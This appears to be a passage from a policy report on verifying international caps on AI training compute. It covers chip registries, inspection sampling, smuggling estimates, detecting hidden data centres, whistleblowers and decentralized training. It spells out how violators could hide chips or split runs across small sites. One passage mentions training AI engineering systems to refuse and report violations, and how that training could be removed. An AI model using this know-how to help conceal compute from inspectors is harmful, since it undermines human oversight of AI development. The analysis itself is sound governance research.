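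- **Location.** The building and server that hold the chip, updated whenever it moves.
- **Failure and disposal.** The date the chip stopped working, where it went for repair, and proof of its destruction.

The last item prevents an owner from writing off a working chip and continuing to use it. The entry should also name whoever operates the chip, because the legal owner may be a joint venture or a company set up only to finance a data centre.

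When both parties must report a transfer, comparing their reports can reveal what one of them left out. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods, so the gap is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling. A registry that listed serial numbers would show which machines were missing from one side's reports.

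### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would test the registry by choosing entries at random, giving the owners little notice and asking to see the chips. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that 300 checks find every chip in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip, whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or 20 million.

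However, 1% of 20 million chips is 200,000, and that many H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. The number of checks has to depend on how few chips could break the cap. The table assumes a registry of 20 million H100s and a violator willing to train for a year:

| Cap | Missing chips needed | Share of registry | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 0.4% | 750 |
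| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.004% | 75,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.0004% | 735,000 |

Sampling each owner separately makes inspection easier at small companies. If a company with 10,000 H100s had moved 800 of them elsewhere, 8% would be missing, and 36 checks would probably reveal it. For an owner with 5 million chips, inspectors would need about 19,000 checks to detect the same loss. A small shortfall is therefore hardest to detect at the largest companies, even though their data centres are the most conspicuous.

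A single missing chip does not prove a violation, since it may be out for repair or a clerk may have made a mistake. Inspectors would need a rule for how many discrepancies justify a full count. They would also have to confirm that each chip matches its registry entry. On-chip location checks might eventually replace some inspection visits.

Sampling from a registry cannot reveal chips that nobody registered. Inspectors could find all 300 sampled chips in place while another million sat in an undeclared building. They can reduce this risk by also choosing chips in a data centre and looking them up in the registry, but only in buildings they can enter. For chips elsewhere, the authority has to compare the number of registry entries with the number of chips that factories made, and nobody has a complete count for older chips.

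### Who owns the chips already sold?

The most detailed public attempt to trace existing chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which combines company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

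These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips. Epoch AI's dataset uses that unit, and its total for the end of 2025 is also about 20 million. The Chinese figure of 1.12 million is also too low to be a count of chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Those H20s amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

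In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in the dataset. It had not properly subtracted chips owned by the cloud company Oracle, which inflated both the "Other" group and the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say whether they used the figures from before or after the correction. If they used the earlier figures, the "Other" group would fall from 3.36 million to about 2.4 million. The error was about as large as the entire remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for.

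That remainder would be enough to break any of the proposed caps many times over. At 40% utilisation, one million H100s perform about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year:

| Cap | Forbidden runs possible in a year | Time to reach the cap if all the chips worked together |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre, Miotti and colleagues) | 12 | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues' example) | 1,250 | 7 hours |
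| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 12,500 | 42 minutes |

These chips are unlikely to all belong to one violator or to all be in one place. Many probably belong to ordinary companies that have had no reason to publish what they own. Epoch AI thinks the most important part of the "Other" group is probably the dozens of "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. The group also includes scientific laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips, and national AI projects. The national projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 and overlap with the neoclouds.

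An authority with legal powers should be able to trace more chips than Epoch AI can from public sources. It could require Nvidia and the server makers to hand over their customer lists, and the customers to report any resales. Lenders are another useful source, because some owners use their chips as collateral for loans, which gives the lenders a reason to verify that the chips exist.

But knowing who owns a chip does not tell inspectors where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the facilities Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. They treat the million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That seems too optimistic, because a company whose purchases are well known could still keep some of its chips in an undeclared building. Similarly, in an agreement between the United States and China, American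 inspectors would want to know where China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents are, and attributing them to "China" does not show their location.

A chip's owner is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though it owned very little of the hardware. The authority would have to combine the registry with cloud companies' billing records to find out who was responsible for a training run.

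The total itself is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives individual estimates as ranges, which usually span a factor of about two. It covers Nvidia only from 2022, Google from 2023 and other designers from 2024, leaves out some smaller designers, and does not subtract retired chips. Such estimates are good enough to compare large companies but far too rough to show that 800 chips are missing.

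Each year of delay also makes the first count larger. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them. They had the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of the total sold by the end of 2025. If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold during 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents. A registry that began now would at least record new chips while investigators accounted for the old ones.

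### What smuggling reveals about resale records

American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, show how well sales records work when some buyers want to evade them. Three groups have estimated how much was smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the earliest of the three estimates for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended it to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) built a separate model:

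| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate for diverted chips is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. It combines an estimate of chips that left legal supply chains, about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an estimate of sales on China's grey market, about 700,000. The two agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators and journalists missed. For the supply-chain estimate, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips were discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The published estimates are also not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based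 its grey-market model on CNAS's.

Publicly reported cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that. In the larger one, American prosecutors indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China, and suggest that much of the rest did too. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that only half of the servers were diverted to China. Smaller cases have gone further through the courts. One, involving a company called Hao Global, led to a plea deal, according to which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

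The Supermicro case shows the weakness of a record that ends with the first buyer. Prosecutors say the buyer had no capacity to store or use the servers it ordered. A registry could have exposed this before delivery by requiring every buyer to name the building where the chips would go and checking that the building had enough space and power for them. The indictment also became public long after the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer. An authority enforcing a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could not wait that long, since even 10,000 H100s reach the cap in a month.

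The other large case is the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which Bloomberg investigated. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. This gap does not establish that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. A registry would make such comparisons between sales and physical inventory routine and require the company to report where the chips were.

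One visit by the seller is not enough, though. In another case on Epoch AI's list, an order worth $120 million was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled. Inspectors need to return after installation, and someone other than the seller should probably send them, because the seller profits from the order.

Smuggling might be easier to control under a shared cap than under export controls. Reselling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so Chinese authorities have little reason to help the United States find them. If China joined an agreement, it could require its dealers to report their sales and customers, but it could also protect those dealers if it wanted to cheat. Only two of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include any measure to detect illegal trade in chips.

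### Chips made outside the tracked supply chain

A registry that starts at TSMC will miss chips from other factories. The most important of these are in China, where Huawei sells a line of AI chips called Ascend. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. But for every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia produces, 4% would still be 400,000, five times what a violator needs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

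The forecast also depends on export controls staying effective and Chinese companies still struggling with high-bandwidth memory. An agreement that included China would put inspectors in Chinese chip factories and packaging plants, as it would elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

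Without Chinese cooperation, outsiders must rely on estimates that differ. Epoch AI's ownership data put China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its newer analysis of customs records and domestic production gives about 10% since 2022. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the ownership figure raises it to about 9%, so smuggling may explain most of the difference. However, the two datasets use different methods and may cover different periods.

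Older chips matter more as a cap gets lower. An A100 has about a third of the H100's speed, so roughly 250 of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Many A100s have probably changed hands since their first sale, and their owners may not have a complete history to give a registry.

Consumer graphics cards, made for video games, are even harder to track. Some AI developers use them, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its count. Registering every gamer's card would be intrusive and reveal almost nothing about large training runs. A better rule would require sellers to report bulk purchases and owners to register large collections, but it would miss someone who bought a few cards at a time from many shops.

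### Legislation and objections

The United States already requires licences for many foreign sales of advanced chips, but a licence records only the planned sale, so it doesn't show where the chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to report diverted chips, and allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. A cap would also need a registry of chips that stay in the United States, which that version of the bill would not cover. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's customs data.

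Chipmakers can object that a registry would expose their customer lists and prices. The authority could limit this by keeping the entries itself, as with the shared ledger of cloud customers. Epoch AI has also traced over three-quarters of the world's AI compute to its owners from public sources, so much of the information is less secret than it appears. Nvidia's public objections have focused on proposals to put backdoors and "kill switches" in its chips, which a registry based on paperwork and inspections would not need.

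Cost is a weaker objection. An H100 costs about $31,000, so even $100 per chip for registration and inspections would add only 0.3% to the price. Delays could cost buyers more, because chips lose value quickly and a company waiting for permission to resell them may lose the sale. The authority could approve transfers between registered owners automatically and review only those to new buyers.

Chipmakers may also fear that foreign customers will switch to suppliers that do not register their chips. Most large customers have no alternative while Huawei produces so few chips, but that could change over a decade, and a registry would give governments a reason to fund other suppliers.

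The most serious objection is that a list of every large collection of AI chips would be useful to thieves, spies and an enemy choosing targets. The authority could store owners' names separately from locations and give inspectors only the entries they need for a visit. The list would add little risk for the largest sites, which satellites can already see. But secrecy may be the main protection for smaller sites, and a strict cap would require the authority to list those too.

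## Can a hidden data centre be found from its power, its building or its staff?

To find unregistered chips, an authority has to spot the building that holds them or hear about it from someone who knows. A data centre with 10,000 H100s is conspicuous because it draws roughly 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity day and night and has to get rid of nearly all of it as heat. A data centre with 100 H100s needs no more cooling than many ordinary commercial buildings, yet it could break the strictest proposed cap on training compute in under ten months.

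### What a data centre looks like from outside

Every outward sign of a data centre has innocent explanations, and an authority can collect only some of them without help:

| Signal | What else produces it | Whose help the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers and chillers in satellite images | Hospitals, hotels, offices, factories | Nobody's |
| Heat in infrared images | Any industry that gives off a lot of heat | Nobody's |
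| High, steady electricity demand | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, cold stores | The electricity company's |
| Substations and grid connections | Factories and neighbouring sites | Nobody's for images, the electricity company's for records |
| Permits for buildings and generators | Any large construction project | Local government's, unless permits are public |
| Orders for transformers and chillers | Hospitals, factories, ordinary data centres | The suppliers' |

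The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a data centre from above. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site and often has a pale, flat roof. A warehouse can look much the same, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges, where a data centre has power and cooling equipment. Backup generators appear as rows of narrow boxes beside the hall. Cooling towers are blocks with large round fans on top, visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel. The smaller fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres per pixel.

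These features also give a rough idea of a site's capacity. Colossus, a data centre in Memphis owned by the American company xAI, holds about 200,000 chips. Epoch AI used the site's visible cooling equipment to estimate a power draw of 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. An inspector could tell from the images that the site was big enough to break any of the proposed caps, but not what its chips had computed.

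Images are also useful for checking what a company has declared. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. That same month, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman were complete, but a satellite image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but in the ordinary sense of the term, they were only nearing completion in August.

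Infrared images might reveal a data centre that looks like something else, though the case for them rests more on physics than on trials. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal images to future research, but expects useful detail from a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

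Paperwork can reveal a planned data centre earlier than images can. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and during that time the owner applies for permits, asks for a grid connection and orders equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents could expose a site. Wasil and colleagues also propose that customs officers look for chip imports far beyond what a region's declared data centres need, and that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. But an owner who puts chips into an existing building needs fewer permits, and a small site can use the same chillers as a hospital, so its orders may not stand out.

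### Recognising a site is easier than searching for one

Analysts already knew where Colossus and the Ajman site were. The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and that even sites of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too generic to recognise. The lowest commercial price it gives for images is about $15 per square kilometre. At that price, a single set covering a country the size of China would cost private researchers around $140 million. A government with its own satellites would not pay that price, but it would still have to sort through pictures of millions of buildings.

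Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. Their main evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four misses are very little evidence for the detection limit, the size below which a method no longer finds sites reliably. The sample evidently contained no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the classifier recognised. If there were 20 and it recognised them all, its true miss rate could still be about one in seven.

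They also do not give a false-alarm rate, which matters a lot in a search. A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads for every million buildings. Inspectors could visit that many sites in a cooperative country, but not in one that refused them entry.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open study. They think the study shows that a site of that size can be detected, but does not establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

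Epoch AI has also mapped large data centres that together hold 15% of the world's AI chips. It found candidates through public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details from permits, company documents and satellite images. The search excluded smaller sites, so the other 85% is not a failure rate. But much of the work depended on documents, which a violator would try not to leave behind.

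### How the signals fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten trace what happens to the visible and electrical signs as a site shrinks:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Share of US commercial buildings with equipment of that type | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones | 335–1,325 |
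| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Cooling towers are common only on much larger buildings, so a tall array beside a building this small looks odd. The 3% figure still amounts to 30,000 in every million buildings, so an analyst would have to go by the size and arrangement of the towers. Koopmanschap and Barten say that data centres have tall arrays on the ground, unlike the small units on some commercial roofs.

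A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers, and the same chillers are used in hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices. One with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing on the outside to distinguish it. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also capture only the outside, and a government can close its airspace to them.

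A data centre's electricity demand stays nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. An electricity company would notice a customer with a flat 10 MW load but could not tell from the load alone that it was training AI, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw steady power. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, whose average capacity is about 75 MW. A steady load of 0.1 MW could belong to any of a very large number of businesses that use refrigeration or operate around the clock.

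The table's data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Their range for sites above 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval, and they think it is probably too low because they lacked data on Chinese sites and on companies' private data centres. They did not estimate the number of sites above 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only place it between the other two counts.

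Images and electricity records work better together. Electricity records may show that an ordinary-looking building uses far too much power for its apparent purpose, and images may show that a customer with a suspicious load is a paper mill. Vibration and noise sensors could help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby first. Intercepting internet traffic is less promising because the chips exchange training data over the site's internal network.

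The figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s is a round number, and 10 MW would supply only about 6,900 at full power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and network, then by 1.14 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. But newer chips do more computing per watt, so the largest site that can escape notice will be able to do more as chips improve.

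### What each cap would require

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If satellites find every larger site and miss every smaller one, that is the most that a single undetected site could do in a year. How much protection that gives depends on the cap:

| Cap | Time on 10,000 hidden H100s | H100s needed to reach the cap in a year | Power of that site |
|---|---|---|---|
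| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre, Miotti and colleagues) | 8 years | 80,000 | 80–120 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues' example) | 29 days | 800 | 0.8–1.2 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 3 days | 80 | 0.08–0.12 MW |

A satellite search would make a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP hard to break at a single site. A violator would need eight times as many chips as the detection limit to finish the run within a year. Staying just below the limit would mean training for eight years on ageing hardware, and the model would probably be obsolete by the end. Splitting the run among several smaller sites would avoid both detection and the delay, if the links between them were good enough.

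Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the violator could use a site of about 1 MW, cooled by the same kind of chillers as a hotel. Satellites could find such a site only if the detection limit fell more than tenfold. Even if the limit is 3.2 MW, the low end of the range that Clymer's sample allows, a site just below it could break the cap in about three months.

Searching by satellite or electricity meter is close to useless for enforcing the 10²⁴ cap in the MIRI draft, because a patient violator could use just 80 chips, which fit in a shipping container. Scher and colleagues want owners to declare every cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold far too low for satellites to check, so their plan has to rely on sales records and people.

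The same calculation gives the lowest cap that the authority could enforce by satellite search alone. To rule out a year-long run over the cap at any single site, it would have to set the cap above 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 2.5 × 10²⁶ if the violator might train in an 8-bit format. Two of the four proposed caps are well above that range and the other two are far below it.

### When the owner is hiding the site

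These limits hold only if nobody is concealing anything, which is unrealistic for a data centre built to break the law. An owner can suppress or disguise every physical signal, at some cost. For example, a site that generates its own electricity does not appear in the electricity company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an authority could not be fully confident that no hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents exist, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

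The difference matters most for the highest cap. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 292 days, so how well satellites protect that cap depends on how well a determined state could conceal about 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the range of possibilities as very uncertain, and a failed search would not prove that no such site exists.

Trying to hide a data centre can also help the authority find it, though. Baker and colleagues argue that an owner who chooses an unusual site to defeat satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building there, and will usually need more money and more accomplices than for an ordinary data centre. They regard satellite images, supplier records and inspections of suspected sites as supplements that violators can get around, and put more weight on the people involved as a way to find a hidden site.

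### The people who know

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three models. OpenAI named 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 85 of them were core contributors. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

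A simple model shows why the number matters. Suppose that everyone who knows about a violation has the same small chance of reporting it during the year, whatever the others do:

| People who know | Chance of at least one report if each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 85 | 57% | 8% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

The percentages are invented, and the model overstates the authority's chance of detecting a violation, because a violator would choose loyal people and watch them. A low cap makes detection harder, since a small site employs fewer people. Staff numbers may also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering, though Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still have to run the organisation and maintain the data centres. They also suggest training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse to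 help with violations and to report them. The violator could have that training removed, but whoever removed it could also reveal the violation.

An authority can try to make each person more likely to report. Wasil and colleagues recommend financial rewards, anonymous channels, legal support and job protection. Their precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement. If the EU paid the same shares of the €600 million fine in the earlier example, an employee could earn €60 million to €180 million. A government that hid a data centre would be unlikely to pay a fine, so the countries that wanted the information would have to fund the reward themselves.

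In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Their findings also support rewards, protection and anonymous reporting. They add that a whistleblower office needs enough staff and money and should advise people who are still deciding whether to come forward. Because every case involves someone who came forward, the study can suggest what helps whistleblowers but cannot show how many witnesses stayed silent.

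The EU already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, according to *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026). The paper examines a subtler risk, that an employer could work out who filed a report from the timing or target of the audit that follows. An authority could reduce this risk at declared data centres by also visiting them at random. A visit to a secret site is much harder to explain as a coincidence, so whistleblowers at secret sites, who have the most valuable information, would be the hardest to protect.

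Some employees might report a violation even without a reward, because people working on a secret project may fear superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues think. But a state can keep its staff from contacting outsiders. Baker and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, which requires the suspected country's consent. Inspectors could also show employees, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, so that the employees could point out omissions.

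Interviews can expose a violation even if everyone lies, because their accounts may contradict one another. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree on a narrow list of topics beforehand. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews much stronger, but do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. Inspectors can also interview only the employees a country has identified to them, and these would presumably not include the staff of a secret site.

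### Following specialists, and spying

An authority that cannot find a hidden data centre might notice that its staff have left their previous jobs. Two of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would monitor where AI researchers work. If several experts in large training runs left their jobs within a few months and stopped publishing, an agency would have a reason to ask what they were doing. Most such moves would be innocent, because start-ups and military laboratories also hire experts and keep their work quiet.

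*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how intelligence agencies could look for forbidden research. They would first identify people and organisations likely to take part. Then they would search financial records for hiring and chip rentals, and talk to researchers and those close to them. They could also run sting operations, with agents posing as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join it or chip owners willing to rent to it. World leaders would declare that joining such a project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders.

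Agencies have used similar methods to look for secret weapons programmes, with mixed results. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But before the 2003 war, American and British agencies reported weapons programmes in Iraq that turned out not to exist. A similar mistake under a compute cap could lead to sanctions, or worse, against a country that had complied.

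Intelligence is also hard to share. The technical body in the MIRI draft would depend mainly on member states for information about hidden projects, and those states would hold back anything that might expose their sources. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. This assumes that neither has a reason to accuse the other falsely or keep quiet about what it knows. Scher and colleagues concede that states may struggle to detect secret efforts even with national intelligence.

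### How likely is discovery?

In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records lead to the rest. If 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 stayed hidden, the equivalent of 300,000 H100s would remain. Used together, those chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months.

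The AI Futures Project also puts the chance of a successful covert project in its scenario at less than 10%. To succeed, the project would have to both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win the race, so the authorities' chance of finding it could be lower than 90%. For example, a 50% chance of staying hidden combined with a 20% chance of moving fast enough would give a 10% chance of success. To break a hard cap, a violator only has to stay hidden until the training run ends, whether or not it gains anything by doing so.

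The group argues that such poor odds would make a covert project pointless. A reader of its blog replied that China might sign the agreement and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States whether or not the secret project succeeded. If that is right, a high chance of discovery will not deter a government unless the consequences of discovery outweigh the benefit of slowing its rival.

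## Can a forbidden run be spread over many small sites?

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take eight years to break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but eight such sites training one model together could do it in about a year if dividing the work didn't slow training. Slow links between sites used to rule this out, but developers have since learned to train over ordinary internet connections. The largest documented run of this kind used about half the compute that the strictest proposed cap allows.

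### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to divide a training run is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every batch, the sites exchange gradients, average them and make the same change to every copy. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run would need about 235,000 of them, so training would last 5,000 years.

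In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication training", which needs far fewer exchanges:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps.
3. Each site sends the others the total change in its parameters.
4. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again.

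DiLoCo found that sites could train without communicating for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance. Later methods also shrink each message. A site can send only the largest changes, round them to a few bits, and save the rest for later messages.

But the copies diverge while they train separately, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. The loss in quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

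### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest internet training run with published details. The table compares it with earlier runs by the companies Prime Intellect and Nous Research, and with a short test by Macrocosmos, reported in TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. The compute figures for Consilience and Orion come from the parameter formula.

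| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 82% |

Orion has the most parameters but used the least compute, because Macrocosmos stopped the test after two days to save money. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in 2025. Even if that is true, the parameter count alone doesn't show how much compute the run used.

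About 20 participants at a time trained Covenant-72B, each using at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over connections limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Sending compressed updates every 30 steps reduced the traffic more than 4,000-fold.

The last column of the table measures only how little time the chips spent waiting, not how good the model was. On a widely used test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67%, against 66% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of slow links. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.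 The run also gives an authority little evidence about whether such training could be hidden, since Covenant AI ran it in the open with at least 70 participants.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, while the compute used in the largest data-centre runs grew fivefold a year. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulated proteins on home computers, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's, at $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

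A run at the lower ceiling would exceed caps of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP but not one of 10²⁷. A run at the higher ceiling would exceed all three, and that much compute would have been enough to train a frontier model in 2025. At 20-fold growth from Covenant-72B, someone would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP by about mid-2026. The runs announced since then are smaller, in parameters or in compute. For example, the network that trained Covenant-72B later produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, which has 10 billion parameters. Growth may have slowed, although a few months is a short time to judge by.

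### A few very large sites

A company that connects several large data centres has a much easier engineering problem, because it can lay its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would be built beside gas power plants with spare capacity and linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre.

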